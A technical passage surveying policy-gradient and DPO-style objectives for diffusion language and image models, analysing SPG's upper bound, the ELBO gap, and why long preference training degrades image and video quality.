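In online reinforcement learning, roughly half the outputs in a batch do worse than average, and the update should make them less likely. Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025), in *SPG*, proposed a remedy for the problem of sign in that setting, under the name sandwiched policy gradient. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and their mean reward is the baseline for each advantage $A_j$. SPG multiplies the advantage by a lower bound on the log-likelihood if it is positive and by an upper bound if it is negative:

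$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{SPG}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{g}\sum_{j=1}^{g} A_j \times \begin{cases}\mathcal{B}_{\pi_\theta}(x_j) & \text{if } A_j \ge 0\\ \mathcal{U}_{\pi_\theta}(x_j) & \text{if } A_j < 0\end{cases}\Big].$$

Multiplying an upper bound by a negative number gives a lower bound on the product. Each term is therefore at most what it would be with exact log-likelihoods, and so is the whole sum.

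The upper bound comes from a family of bounds due to Alfréd Rényi. For any exponent $\kappa \ge 1$,

$$\log p(x) \le \frac{1}{\kappa}\log \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\Big[\Big(\frac{p(x,z)}{q(z \mid x)}\Big)^{\kappa}\Big].$$

(Wang and colleagues call the exponent $\beta$, which here already stands for the strength of the penalty.) With $\kappa = 1$ the right-hand side equals the log-likelihood, and larger exponents make it looser. For the two orders, the ratio inside the brackets is simply the text's probability under each order, so the bound is easy to compute:

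| Probability (left first, right first) | Log-likelihood | ELBO | Upper bound, $\kappa = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | −0.693 | −1.204 | −0.446 |
| 0.9, 0.01 | −0.787 | −2.355 | −0.452 |
| 0.09, 0.1 | −2.354 | −2.355 | −2.352 |

To lower the upper bound much, training has to reduce the text's probability under the order that usually produces it, because reducing the probability under the other order barely changes the bound.

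This general bound needs the probability of complete routes, which is expensive for long texts. Wang and colleagues derive a version that needs only predictions of single tokens in randomly masked copies. In continuous time, and leaving out a constant $C$ that does not depend on the network, it is

$$\tilde{\mathcal{U}}_{\pi_\theta}(x) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \mathbb{E}_{t,z_t}\Big[w(t)\,\mathbf{1}(i\text{ masked})\;\pi_\theta(x^i \mid z_t)^{\kappa}\Big].$$

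For the usual linear schedule, $w(t)$ is $1/t$. The ELBO uses the same terms as $\tilde{\mathcal{U}}$, but with the logarithm inside the expectation and no exponent. The weights average to one for each token, so both formulas take the logarithm of a weighted mean of the probabilities that the network gives that token in different masked contexts. The ELBO uses the geometric mean, in which the smallest probabilities count heavily, while $\tilde{\mathcal{U}}$ uses a power mean, in which large ones dominate. As $\kappa$ goes to zero, $\tilde{\mathcal{U}}$ approaches the ELBO.

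Without the constant, $\tilde{\mathcal{U}}$ may not be an upper bound on the log-likelihood. The constant is zero only if $\kappa$ is at least the number of tokens, whereas Wang and colleagues used values of $\kappa$ from 1 to 2 on responses of 256 tokens. For the two-token text, with the network's predictions from the earlier masking example, $\tilde{\mathcal{U}}$ is −0.868 for $\kappa = 1$ and −0.741 for $\kappa = 1.5$, both below the log-likelihood of −0.693. At $\kappa = 2$, which equals the number of tokens, $\tilde{\mathcal{U}}$ is −0.644, above the log-likelihood.

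Restoring the constant makes the upper bound valid again, but too loose to be useful. Under a linear schedule with $S$ steps, a token is equally likely to be masked at any step, and the constant is $(n^2/\kappa)\log S$, which grows without limit as $S$ increases. For 256 tokens, 128 steps and $\kappa = 1.5$, it adds about 212,000 to an upper bound on a log-likelihood, which can never exceed zero. Dropping the constant doesn't change the gradient, so SPG is a legitimate training procedure, but the guarantee implied by "sandwiched" is of no practical use in the experiments.

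The gradient of $\tilde{\mathcal{U}}$ better explains why the method might help. It weights each masked context in proportion to $\pi_\theta(x^i \mid z_t)^\kappa$, so it concentrates on contexts in which the network confidently predicted the token. Those contexts tend to lie on the routes that produced the text, so this weighting is closer to the true gradient's posterior weighting than the ELBO's even weighting is.

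Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a text of two tokens, "AA", in a language whose only words are A and B. Let $a$ be the probability of the first A when the second is visible, and $b$ its probability when both are masked. For this token the two formulas and their slopes are

$$\mathcal{B} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log a + \log b), \quad \frac{\partial \mathcal{B}}{\partial a} = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad \tilde{\mathcal{U}} = \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\frac{a^\kappa + b^\kappa}{2}, \quad \frac{\partial \tilde{\mathcal{U}}}{\partial a} = \frac{a^{\kappa-1}}{a^\kappa + b^\kappa},$$

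and the slopes in $b$ follow by swapping the letters. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, the ELBO has a slope of 0.56 in $a$ and 5.0 in $b$. Minimising it mostly pushes down the probability that is already small, and once that reaches zero the ELBO is minus infinity, however large the other one remains. With $\kappa = 2$, the slopes of $\tilde{\mathcal{U}}$ are 1.10 and 0.12, so minimising it attacks the large probability first. For outputs with a positive advantage the preference reverses, because there it is useful to raise the smaller probability. The contrast fades as the exponent shrinks. At $\kappa = 1$, the value that Wang and colleagues used for Sudoku, $\tilde{\mathcal{U}}$ has the same slope in $a$ as in $b$.

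### Estimating the upper bound

The logarithm in $\tilde{\mathcal{U}}$ is outside the expectation, which makes it harder to estimate than the ELBO. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of a noisy average is too low in expectation, and SPG averages over only two masked copies of each response. This bias again lowers what is supposed to be an upper bound. The inequality $\log u \le u - 1$ gives a looser version that can be estimated from random masks without bias, but it performed worse in experiments. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its greater distance from the log-likelihood.

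They also tried the mixture $\omega\,\tilde{\mathcal{U}} + (1-\omega)\,\mathcal{B}$ for responses with negative advantage. The ELBO term gives some weight to tokens that the network predicts with little confidence, to which the upper bound gives almost none. They show that for each network parameter some value of $\omega$ minimises the variance of the gradient, and that this minimum is generally lower than the variance with either bound alone. The experiments fix $\omega$ at 0.5, for which the result doesn't guarantee an improvement over the better of the two bounds. The mixture still had smaller and steadier gradients throughout training.

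SPG also changes where the masks fall. Its sampler generates responses in blocks of 32 tokens from left to right, so uniformly random masks would mostly give the network contexts that never arise during generation. The training loop therefore picks one block at random, masks some of its tokens, leaves the earlier blocks almost entirely unmasked and masks the later ones completely. This reduces sampler mismatch, an error separate from the gap.

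### What the upper bound contributes

Wang and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned LLaDA, using six responses per prompt, on four tasks: the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH500, Countdown (reaching a target number by combining three given ones) and four-by-four Sudoku. For Sudoku they kept all puzzles with certain solutions out of the training data, so that the model could not succeed by memorising solved grids. At a length of 256 tokens, SPG with the mixture reached the following accuracies:

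| | LLaDA | Best earlier method | SPG with mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.2 | 82.5 | 86.1 |
| MATH500 | 32.4 | 37.4 | 40.0 |
| Countdown | 16.8 | 52.3 | 70.7 |
| Sudoku | 27.7 | 67.0 | 94.0 |

Results on programming were less consistent. The mixture beat the best earlier method on MBPP, 50.6 to 45.9, but trailed slightly on HumanEval, 39.0 to 39.6.

These comparisons change several things at once. A cleaner test keeps the rest of SPG fixed and varies only the treatment of responses with negative advantage. The accuracies below are averages over generation lengths of 128, 256 and 512 tokens:

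| Treatment of negative advantages | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| $\tilde{\mathcal{U}}$ | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Mixture | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Lowering the ELBO of a poor response doesn't guarantee that its likelihood falls, yet doing so accounts for 60% to 90% of the improvement from ignoring poor responses to using the mixture, depending on the task. Either much of the apparent fall in their likelihood is real, or training on it helps for another reason. In the two-order example, 8% of the fall was real, but that example is probably harsher than the typical case.

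The mixture improves accuracy further on all four tasks, but mostly by small amounts. Countdown and Sudoku each have 256 test puzzles, so an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of almost three points at any one length. The mixture's 2.8-point lead over the ELBO on Countdown is no larger than that, and its one-point lead on MATH500 is even smaller relative to its standard error. The 7.6-point lead on Sudoku is harder to attribute to chance. On that task, reward rose quickly with the ELBO and then levelled off, as expected if training was increasingly widening the gap. With $\tilde{\mathcal{U}}$, reward rose more slowly and less steadily but ended higher.

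Wang and colleagues picked each checkpoint by its accuracy on the test questions, which inflates every method's score. They picked $\kappa$ from 1, 1.5 and 2 in the same way, but only the variants with an upper bound had this extra setting to tune. On Countdown, $\tilde{\mathcal{U}}$ scored 66.4, 66.8 and 69.3 with the three exponents, and only the last beat the ELBO. On Sudoku, it scored 86.1 with $\kappa = 1$ but 37.7 and 29.3 with the larger exponents. The mixture's Sudoku score fell less, from 90.0 to 84.6 and then 55.2.

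Exponents below 1 do not give an upper bound even in theory. Yet with $\kappa = 0.5$, $\tilde{\mathcal{U}}$ alone scored 81.8 on GSM8K, 36.8 on MATH500 and 71.5 on Countdown, in each case at least as good as with any exponent of 1 or more. Sudoku was again the exception, at 58.5. These results are hard to explain by the validity of the bound. They fit the view that performance depends mainly on how contexts are weighted, and that the best weighting differs between tasks.

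On Countdown, the masks had a larger effect than the choice of bound. Replacing SPG's block-wise masks with uniformly random ones lowered accuracy from 69.9 to 62.8 with the mixture and from 69.3 to 45.4 with $\tilde{\mathcal{U}}$ alone. On MATH500, the same change lowered accuracy by 1.5 points with the mixture and did not lower it with $\tilde{\mathcal{U}}$ alone.

Two alternatives did worse. The first adds a constant to all rewards so that no advantage is negative, then uses the ELBO throughout. With exact likelihoods and fresh samples, the constant would not affect the expected gradient. With ELBOs, it adds further training on the model's own outputs, whether good or bad. This approach reached 25.4 or 31.6 on Countdown, depending on the reinforcement-learning algorithm. The second removes the gap by replacing the ELBO with the trajectory likelihood, the probability of all the sampling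 steps that led to the response. In the reimplementation by Wang and colleagues, it still scored only 46.1 on Countdown and 35.5 on MATH500, and each update took 7.5 minutes instead of 0.6.

Later results further weaken the case for the upper bound. *GDSD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares SPG with ESPO, a more recent method that uses the ELBO for both good and bad responses. ESPO averaged 81.0 on Countdown, 86.0 on Sudoku and 39.5 on MATH500, while SPG averaged 69.9, 82.4 and 38.4. SPG did better on GSM8K, with 84.2 against 82.4. Some of these scores come from the original papers and others from new runs, and the training set-ups differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the choice of bound. But it does show that a method without an upper bound can match or beat SPG on several tasks.

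### Is the gap negligible?

Researchers disagree about how much the gap matters. Zhu and colleagues consider it negligible for a well-trained model, but they cite three papers in support and do not measure it themselves. One of the three is the 2020 paper by Ho, Jain and Abbeel that made denoising diffusion a leading method for images. It reports likelihood bounds for test images but no exact likelihoods, so it cannot establish the size of the gap, and it does not deal with masked text.

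Tang and colleagues call the gap non-negligible and say it degrades performance, citing a 2026 workshop paper for both claims, *Diffusion Policy Optimization Without Drifting Apart* by Jiang, Feng and colleagues. They also say such errors can make training collapse, citing *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026). But poor performance is indirect evidence about the gap, because noise in the ELBO estimates and sampler mismatch also distort the importance ratio. Tang and colleagues treat all three as parts of one problem, and their own experiments compare rewards and accuracies, which cannot separate their effects.

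Part of the disagreement may be about units, since the same gap can be negligible in one calculation and important in another. Take a response of 256 tokens with a log-likelihood of −128 and a gap of 0.01 per token. The total gap is 2.56, or 2% of the log-likelihood, which most people evaluating a language model would ignore. But if the gap under one policy were 2.56 larger than under the other, the importance ratio for the whole response would be wrong by a factor of 13. In a DPO score with $\beta = 0.1$, the same difference on one of the two responses would cause an error of 0.26.

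The more basic difficulty is that Zhu and colleagues' claim concerns well-trained models, and preference training changes the model. Pre-training keeps the gap small because its loss is the negative ELBO, which equals the negative log-likelihood plus the gap. Widening the gap on a training text therefore raises the loss as much as an equal drop in log-likelihood. The same holds for winners in preference training, but for losers a wider gap lowers the loss as much as an equal drop in log-likelihood.

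This can happen even when the gap starts at zero. The second text in the two-order example had probability 0.5 under either order, so it had no gap. If training cuts the probability under one order to 0.05 and leaves the other at 0.5, the ELBO falls by 1.151 and the log-likelihood by 0.598. Just over half of the ELBO's fall therefore reflects a lower log-likelihood, and the rest is a new gap of 0.553. If training instead lowers both probabilities by the same factor, the ELBO and the log-likelihood fall by the same amount.

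The general rule for a text that starts without a gap follows from a short expansion. Let $\delta_z$ be the change in the log-probability of the text under order $z$. Then

$$G_{\text{after}} = \log \mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{\delta_z}\big] - \mathbb{E}_q[\delta_z] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}_q[\delta_z].$$

If the changes vary between orders with a standard deviation of 0.1, the new gap is about 0.005. If the standard deviation is 3 and the changes roughly follow a normal distribution, the gap is about 4.5. Zhu and colleagues' position is therefore sound for small updates to a nearly consistent model, where the ELBO and the log-likelihood have almost the same gradient. It also holds for larger updates if they affect all orders alike. That is conceivable, since one network makes the predictions for every order and random masks train it on all of them.

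But a small gap after pre-training is no evidence that updates have this form, especially on losers, where the loss rewards the opposite. Testing this would require measuring the gap on the same winners and losers before and after preference training, and neither side bases its argument on such a measurement. SPG's results on Sudoku at most hint that the gap grew enough to matter there, while the success of plain ELBO training on the other tasks suggests that it often did not.

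## What goes wrong when training on fixed preference pairs

Long training runs on a fixed set of pairs often make images and videos worse while the loss keeps falling. According to some proposed explanations, the cause is the way Diffusion-DPO approximates the likelihood. Others concern the DPO loss itself and would apply equally to a language model with exact likelihoods.

### Winner and loser getting worse together

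The preference score does not measure absolute quality. As the numerical example for Diffusion-DPO showed, it can be just as high when the policy has become worse on both images as when it has improved on the preferred one.

In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained SD1.5 with Diffusion-DPO for 2,000 steps. The errors on both winners and losers tended to rise while the margin between them widened. In longer runs, PickScore and HPSv2 first improved and then levelled off or fell, and the images developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts.

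They trace the problem to overlapping gradients. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two errors with respect to the network's parameters. An update of size $\eta$ that pushes the winner's error down and the loser's error up changes the winner's error by about

$$-\eta\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \lambda\, g_w^\top g_l\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the loser and equals 1 in Diffusion-DPO. Suppose $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 4$ and $g_w^\top g_l = 1.2$. The winner's error then rises by $0.2\eta$ and the loser's by $2.8\eta$, so the margin improves even though the model has become worse on both images. Any $\lambda$ below 0.83 would have kept the winner's error from rising.

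Diffusion-SDPO therefore shrinks the loser's gradient whenever it overlaps with the winner's. Computing the exact limit on $\lambda$ takes about 70% more time per step, so Fu and colleagues estimate it from the prediction errors alone and multiply the estimate by a safety factor, which is 0.1 for Diffusion-DPO on SD1.5. The guarantee for the winner holds only for the exact limit and for very small steps, but training with the estimate scored almost the same in their tests.

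On SD1.5, the safeguard raised two automatic scores, PickScore from 21.31 to 21.74 and ImageReward from 0.17 to 0.62. Supervised fine-tuning, which ignores the rejected images, reached 21.68 and 0.66. Much of the safeguarded method's gain may come from behaving like supervised fine-tuning, because its safety factor is so small. On SDXL, where supervised fine-tuning makes the model worse, the safeguard still helped, but less, raising PickScore from 22.88 to 23.08 and ImageReward from 1.016 to 1.033.

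Using exact likelihoods would not make DPO sensitive to how good a pair is in absolute terms. The normalising constant $Z(c)$ cancels between winner and loser in DPO's derivation, which removes all of that information. Language models have the same problem. DPOP, one of the methods that Fu and colleagues compare against, protects the winner's likelihood and comes from work on autoregressive language models.

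A fall in the winner's likelihood can be correct. Under the ideal policy, the log-likelihood of an output changes by $r/\beta - \log Z(c)$ relative to the reference model. If $\beta$ is 1 and nearly everything the reference model produces for a prompt has a reward of 2, then $\log Z(c)$ is about 2. The log-likelihoods of a winner with reward 1 and a loser with reward 0 should then fall by about 1 and 2, respectively. This case is realistic for SDXL, whose own images are better than most of those in the training pairs.

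Exact likelihoods would help in one respect, because probabilities sum to one. If both images in a pair become less probable, other outputs must become more probable. ELBOs have no such constraint, so the ELBO of every possible image can fall at once if the gaps between ELBOs and log-likelihoods widen. But even with exact likelihoods, the loss doesn't ensure that the lost probability goes to good images.

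### Unstable noise levels and unfamiliar pairs

Video models can fail more abruptly. In *SDPO* (a different method from Diffusion-SDPO), Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained the video generator CogVideoX-2B on 10,000 pairs of its own outputs, ranked by people. Before this training, the model scored 80.91 on VBench, an automatic benchmark of video quality and agreement with the prompt. Diffusion-DPO raised the score to 81.16 after 500 steps, but by 1,000 steps it had fallen to 67.28.

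Yang and colleagues first blame the noise levels. For each timestep $t$, they divided the probability of a denoising step under the policy by its probability under the forward process. This ratio, $w(t)$, was close to one for timesteps between 500 and 600 out of 1,000, where winners and losers also separated clearly. Below 100, the ratio was low, and the probabilities of both videos fluctuated and often fell together. In their formulas, a small $t$ means an almost clean video, although they describe these steps as the noisy ones. The distributions for these steps are very narrow, so a slight error in the predicted mean is enough to make the ratio tiny.

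The simpler of the two proposed remedies, DPO-C&M, multiplies the loss at each timestep by $w(t)$, clipped to a range around one. The other, SDPO, multiplies the score inside the sigmoid by the clipped *inverse* of $w(t)$, using the larger of the two values for the pair. After 1,000 steps, DPO-C&M scored 81.46 and SDPO scored 81.68, with no sign of collapse. Annotators who ranked videos for 200 prompts put SDPO first in 67% of cases, DPO-C&M in 29%, and either Diffusion-DPO or the untrained model in the remaining 4%. On two other video models, SDPO beat Diffusion-DPO by 0.3 to 0.4 points on VBench.

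The stabilising effect is large, but the explanation is less convincing, because both remedies prevent the collapse even though one gives doubtful timesteps a smaller weight and the other a larger multiplier. The comparison also used $\beta = 2$ for Diffusion-DPO and 0.02 for the new methods. Diffusion-DPO probably wouldn't have done better at 0.02, since very small values made it perform worse than the untrained model in a separate sweep. But that sweep used a fixed training length, so it can't show what causes the later collapse. When Yang and colleagues restricted Diffusion-DPO to timesteps 400 to 700, scores were higher and steadier for a while, but the model still collapsed.

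An exact log-likelihood would combine all noise levels into one number, so no single level could dominate an update by chance. That should remove the instability caused by drawing one timestep at a time. The collapse within the supposedly safe range suggests that another cause would remain, and an obvious candidate is that the loss does not measure absolute quality.

The second cause they give is data that the model would not produce itself. To exaggerate the effect, they paired winners from HunyuanVideo, a much stronger generator, with losers from CogVideoX-2B. The probabilities of winners and losers then fell together, with little separation early on, and $w(t)$ was lower than for the model's own videos. They call this off-policy bias and present SDPO as a correction for it.

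The Bradley-Terry formula holds for any two outputs, whatever their source, so DPO with exact likelihoods does not need pairs from the current policy. "Bias" may therefore be the wrong word for the problem with pairs from other sources. Training on them teaches the model to rank videos it would almost never generate, and it can learn to distinguish HunyuanVideo's outputs from CogVideoX's without learning what makes a video good. Exact likelihoods would not supply the missing comparisons between videos the model is likely to generate. Fresh data alone isn't sufficient either. In a test with ten rounds of newly generated pairs, ranked by a reward model, Diffusion-DPO still deteriorated from round to round.

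### Ranking half-finished images

People judge finished images, but Diffusion-DPO applies their preference at every noise level. An image may win because of its colours even though its layout is worse. In that case the label is wrong at high noise levels, because the model determines the layout while the image is still mostly noise. *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks* (Wu, Huang et al., ICCV 2025) raised this problem.

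Wu and colleagues experiment with D3PO, a relative of Diffusion-DPO that does not use a fixed dataset. The policy generates two images, a reward model ranks them, and the DPO loss then compares the denoising steps that led to each. An earlier improvement estimates the finished image from each partly denoised image and scores the estimate with the reward model. Wu and colleagues object that this score reflects all the denoising steps so far, and they want to credit each step only with the change in reward it causes.

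It is hard to see how this could change the ranking in their algorithm, because both candidates at a step start from the same noisy image, so subtracting that image's estimated reward lowers both scores equally. The printed formula also subtracts in the wrong direction. Yet they report that choosing the best of eight candidates at every step gave a final aesthetic score of 6.24 with their measure, compared with 6.02 with the earlier one. Either the code doesn't compute what the text describes, or the gain has another source.

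Exact likelihoods would fix wrong intermediate labels more completely than the other failures discussed here, because they are computed for the finished image and so require no labels for half-finished ones. Averaging over several noise levels inside the sigmoid, as VRPO does for text, is a partial fix that needs less compute. The winner then has to score higher than the loser only on average, rather than at every level.

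Wu and colleagues also found that the loser's likelihood kept rising during D3PO training with each of three reward signals. This is the opposite of what Fu and colleagues saw, but the score does not reflect it either, because the score improves as long as the winner's likelihood rises faster. D3PO uses the exact Gaussian probabilities of single denoising steps rather than an ELBO, so this result is direct evidence that the bound does not cause this failure.

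Their remedy, RDPO, adds a penalty that applies only when the loser has become more probable than under the reference model. (As printed, the term has the wrong sign and would reward this increase.) RDPO raised D3PO's aesthetic score from 6.46 to 7.33 and had similar effects on two other methods. But the same aesthetic scorer supplied the training signal, so these numbers partly measure how well the model learned to produce outputs that score highly on it. On prompts unlike the training prompts, D3PO scored 5.20, below the untrained model's 5.28, while RDPO scored 5.77. Wu and colleagues used no human raters and did not include Diffusion-DPO in their result tables.

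### Drifting away from realistic images

Natural images occupy a tiny region of the space of possible pixel values. This region is often pictured as a thin curved surface, or manifold. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* that preference training pushes a flow model's outputs off this surface, and that much reward hacking results from this drift.

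One dimension is enough to see the force at work. At high noise, the corrupted winner and loser look almost the same to the network, so it has to give nearly the same prediction $v$ for both. Say that the winner's correct velocity is 1, the loser's is −1 and the reference model predicts 0. The difference between the two squared errors is

$$(v-1)^2 - (v+1)^2 = -4v,$$

which gives a preference score of $4\beta v$. The loss falls as $v$ grows and has no minimum, so training pushes the prediction towards the winner's value and then past it. Only the sigmoid slows it down. With $\beta = 1$, the weight on the gradient falls to 0.018 when $v$ reaches 1. With $\beta = 100$, it is that small at $v = 0.01$, and the model hardly leaves the reference.

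A toy experiment shows both extremes. Han and colleagues trained a small flow model on points from a curved surface with two preferred bumps and a dip to avoid. They then fine-tuned it in several ways and counted how many of 10,000 samples landed in the preferred region and how many lay within 0.15 of the surface:

| Method | Preferred region | On the surface | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-DPO, $\beta=1$ | 92.0% | 0% | 0% |
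| Flow-DPO, $\beta=10$ | 76.7% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Flow-DPO, $\beta=100$ | 43.4% | 88.2% | 37.7% |
| Diffusion-SDPO, $\beta=1$ | 66.1% | 21.6% | 21.5% |
| Training on winners only | 93.6% | 88.3% | 83.4% |
| ThermoDPO-weighted, $\beta=1$ | 92.7% | 92.2% | 87.6% |

ThermoDPO is their remedy. Write $d_w$ and $d_l$ for the policy-minus-reference errors on winner and loser, $\ell_w$ for the policy's own error on the winner, and $\tau$ for a temperature, set to $t/\beta$. The version used in the experiments has the loss

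$$\tau \log\Big(1 + e^{(d_w - d_l)/\tau} + e^{(1-t)^2 \ell_w/\tau}\Big).$$

Without the last term, this is the Flow-DPO loss up to scale. The last term keeps the loss from falling below $(1-t)^2\ell_w$, so a model is penalized for denoising the winner badly, regardless of how it denoises the loser. ThermoDPO thus restores some of the absolute information that DPO cancels. Han and colleagues also prove that the original version of the loss limits how far a reconstructed winner can lie from the data, though they note that this result does not extend to the distribution of generated images.

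On real images, a narrow reward provokes the drift most easily. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after fine-tuning on pairs chosen for correctly rendered text, with a guidance scale of 4.5 (guidance strengthens the prompt's influence during sampling). GenEval tests whether the requested objects appear with the right attributes, and HPSv3 is a model of human preferences.

| | Text accuracy | GenEval | HPSv3 |
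|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 |
| Flow-DPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 |
| Flow-DPO with a KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 |
| Winners only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 |
| ThermoDPO-weighted | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 |

Plain Flow-DPO improved text accuracy and worsened every other metric, as the theory predicts. ThermoDPO had the best average gain over four metrics, 16.0% compared with 13.1% for training on winners only, but text accuracy dominates that average. On the three metrics that were not used to select the pairs, training on winners only gained 9.0% and ThermoDPO 5.5%. In a human comparison on 30 prompts, raters generally preferred ThermoDPO's images for visual quality, and its text accuracy was competitive.

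Han and colleagues call the drift "theoretically illegal" because the ideal DPO policy only reweights what the reference model can already produce. Taken literally, that restriction rules nothing out for a trained flow model, because a smooth, reversible flow that starts from Gaussian noise gives some density to every point. The surface can therefore only mean a region of high density. Training on a finite set of pairs also can't reach the ideal policy, because each pair usually appears with a single fixed verdict, and the loss then rewards larger scores without limit.

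Exact likelihoods would not change either of these things. The log-likelihood of a Gaussian with fixed width is a constant minus a squared error, so in the one-dimensional example, exact DPO would push the mean past the winner in the same way. If judges disagreed about the pair 27% of the time and the data recorded the disagreement, the best score would be finite, at about 1.

### A sigmoid around a regression error

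The criticism so far has been that Diffusion-DPO pushes too far, but Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Linear-DPO* that it also stops too early. They say the sigmoid suits ranking, where a pair needs no further training once the model ranks it correctly, but denoising is a regression task, which improves through many small corrections over a long period. They add that multipliers such as 2,500 make the weight on a pair change sharply, which forces practitioners to use learning rates as low as $10^{-8}$.

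Linear-DPO removes the multiplier from the size of the update, keeping it only inside the score $s$, and replaces the sigmoid weight with a straight line clipped at both ends:

| Score $s$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid weight, $\sigma(-s)$ | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| Linear weight, $0.5 - 0.2s$, at least 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

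The linear and sigmoid weights are similar up to a score of 2. Between about 2 and 4.6 the linear weight is smaller, and above that its floor of 0.01 keeps updates going that the sigmoid would have stopped. The other change, making the reference model a moving average of the policy, may matter more. At the best setting, the reference trails the policy by roughly 200 updates. As it catches up, scores shrink back towards zero and the weights recover, but nothing ties the policy to the original model any longer.

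On SD1.5 with Pick-a-Pic prompts, Linear-DPO reached a PickScore of 21.77, compared with 21.19 for Diffusion-DPO and 21.37 for supervised fine-tuning. On SDXL, its lead over Diffusion-DPO was smaller (22.83 to 22.71), and both methods scored 7.16 on HPSv3. Li and colleagues used only automatic judges, and the SDXL margin in PickScore is smaller than the disagreement between research groups. On SDXL with prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark, they found that Diffusion-DPO raised PickScore from 22.88 to 23.25, while Fu and colleagues measured a slight drop from 22.90 to 22.88.

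Han and colleagues included Linear-DPO in their toy experiment, and the results support both complaints. With $\beta = 500$, Flow-DPO put only 41.8% of samples in the preferred region but kept 88.3% on the surface. Linear-DPO put 89.6% in the preferred region and kept 44.6% on the surface. So the sigmoid stops training early, but it also limits the damage that further training would do. At $\beta = 10$, Linear-DPO did reasonably well on both measures, with 85.8% in the preferred region and 78.0% on the surface.

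The shape of the weight does not depend on how the likelihood is computed, so exact likelihoods would not fix this problem. The fading weight seems useful for language models, since Rafailov and colleagues saw a model degenerate without any such weight.

### Objectives that drop or change the likelihood ratio

Some researchers have replaced the objective instead of repairing it. DMPO, short for divergence minimization preference optimization, trains the policy to match a preferred target distribution under the reverse KL divergence, which favours concentrating on good outputs over covering all of them. DSPO compares scores, the gradients of the log-density with respect to the image, to stay closer to how diffusion models learn in pre-training. Fu and colleagues ran both alongside Diffusion-DPO on SD1.5, with and without their safeguard:

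| | PickScore | ImageReward | PickScore with safeguard | ImageReward with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 0.17 | 21.74 | 0.62 |
| DMPO | 21.31 | 0.32 | 21.82 | 0.71 |
| DSPO | 21.68 | 0.65 | 21.72 | 0.66 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.68 | 0.66 | – | – |

In a reimplementation, DMPO ties with Diffusion-DPO on PickScore, and the winner's error gradually rises under both. The reimplementation may have missed something, because DMPO had no official code. Li and colleagues show DMPO ahead, with 21.95 against 21.44 for Diffusion-DPO on prompts from the same benchmark, but they copied DMPO's figures from its original paper, so the two scores come from different evaluations. DSPO puts increasing weight on the winner during training, which may be why it ends up level with supervised fine-tuning and gains little from the safeguard.

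DDSPO does not need labelled images. At each noise level, it contrasts the reference model's predictions under the original prompt with its predictions under a deliberately degraded prompt, and trains the policy towards the former. Each level therefore has its own comparison, which avoids the practice Wu and colleagues criticise of applying labels for finished images to every noise level. But these comparisons reflect how well the model follows the prompt, while people's preferences between images also depend on other qualities.

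FlowCPO, by the group behind ThermoDPO, keeps the labelled pairs and gets rid of the minus sign. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCPO*, combine the policy's velocity $v_\theta$ with that of a slowly updated copy, $v_{\text{old}}$, in two mirrored ways:

$$\mu = (1-b)\,v_{\text{old}} + b\,v_\theta, \qquad \nu = (1+b)\,v_{\text{old}} - b\,v_\theta.$$

The loss is the squared error of $\mu$ on the winner plus $\lambda$ times the squared error of $\nu$ on the loser. If the policy moves away from the loser, $\nu$ moves towards it, so the model learns from losers without maximising an error. Under certain regularity conditions, both errors are upper bounds on negative log-likelihoods, and both have a plus sign in the loss, which avoids the sign problem in the DPO score. However, the bounds apply to $\mu$ and $\nu$, not to $v_\theta$, the model that generates the images.

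In the one-dimensional example, with $b = \lambda = 1$ and $v_{\text{old}}$ fixed at 0, the loss is $2(v-1)^2$, so training now stops exactly at the winner's value. But $v_{\text{old}}$ is a moving average of the policy, and the minimum is always at $v_{\text{old}} + 1$. As $v_{\text{old}}$ follows the policy, the minimum moves too, and the prediction again runs past the winner. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the prediction would settle at 1.22, still above the winner's value of 1. The paper cautions that a nonnegative loss does not guarantee stable training.

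FlowCPO did best when the reference model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, generated the pairs. At a guidance scale of 3.0, it scored 0.84 on GenEval, compared with 0.81 for Flow-DPO and 0.74 for training on winners only. The three scored 0.87, 0.74 and 0.70 on text accuracy. Han and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each task, averaged results over five runs and used only automatic judges.

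The ranking of the methods changed when the training data was a public collection of images from other models. At the same guidance scale, Flow-DPO barely improved on the untrained model, scoring 0.61 against 0.59 on GenEval and 0.48 against 0.47 on text accuracy. FlowCPO, with $b = 1$, reached 0.70 and 0.56. Training only on winners reached 0.67 and 0.53, but did better than FlowCPO on several reward models, including PickScore. These results fit the concern about unfamiliar pairs, and the weakness also affects losses that aren't built on likelihood ratios.

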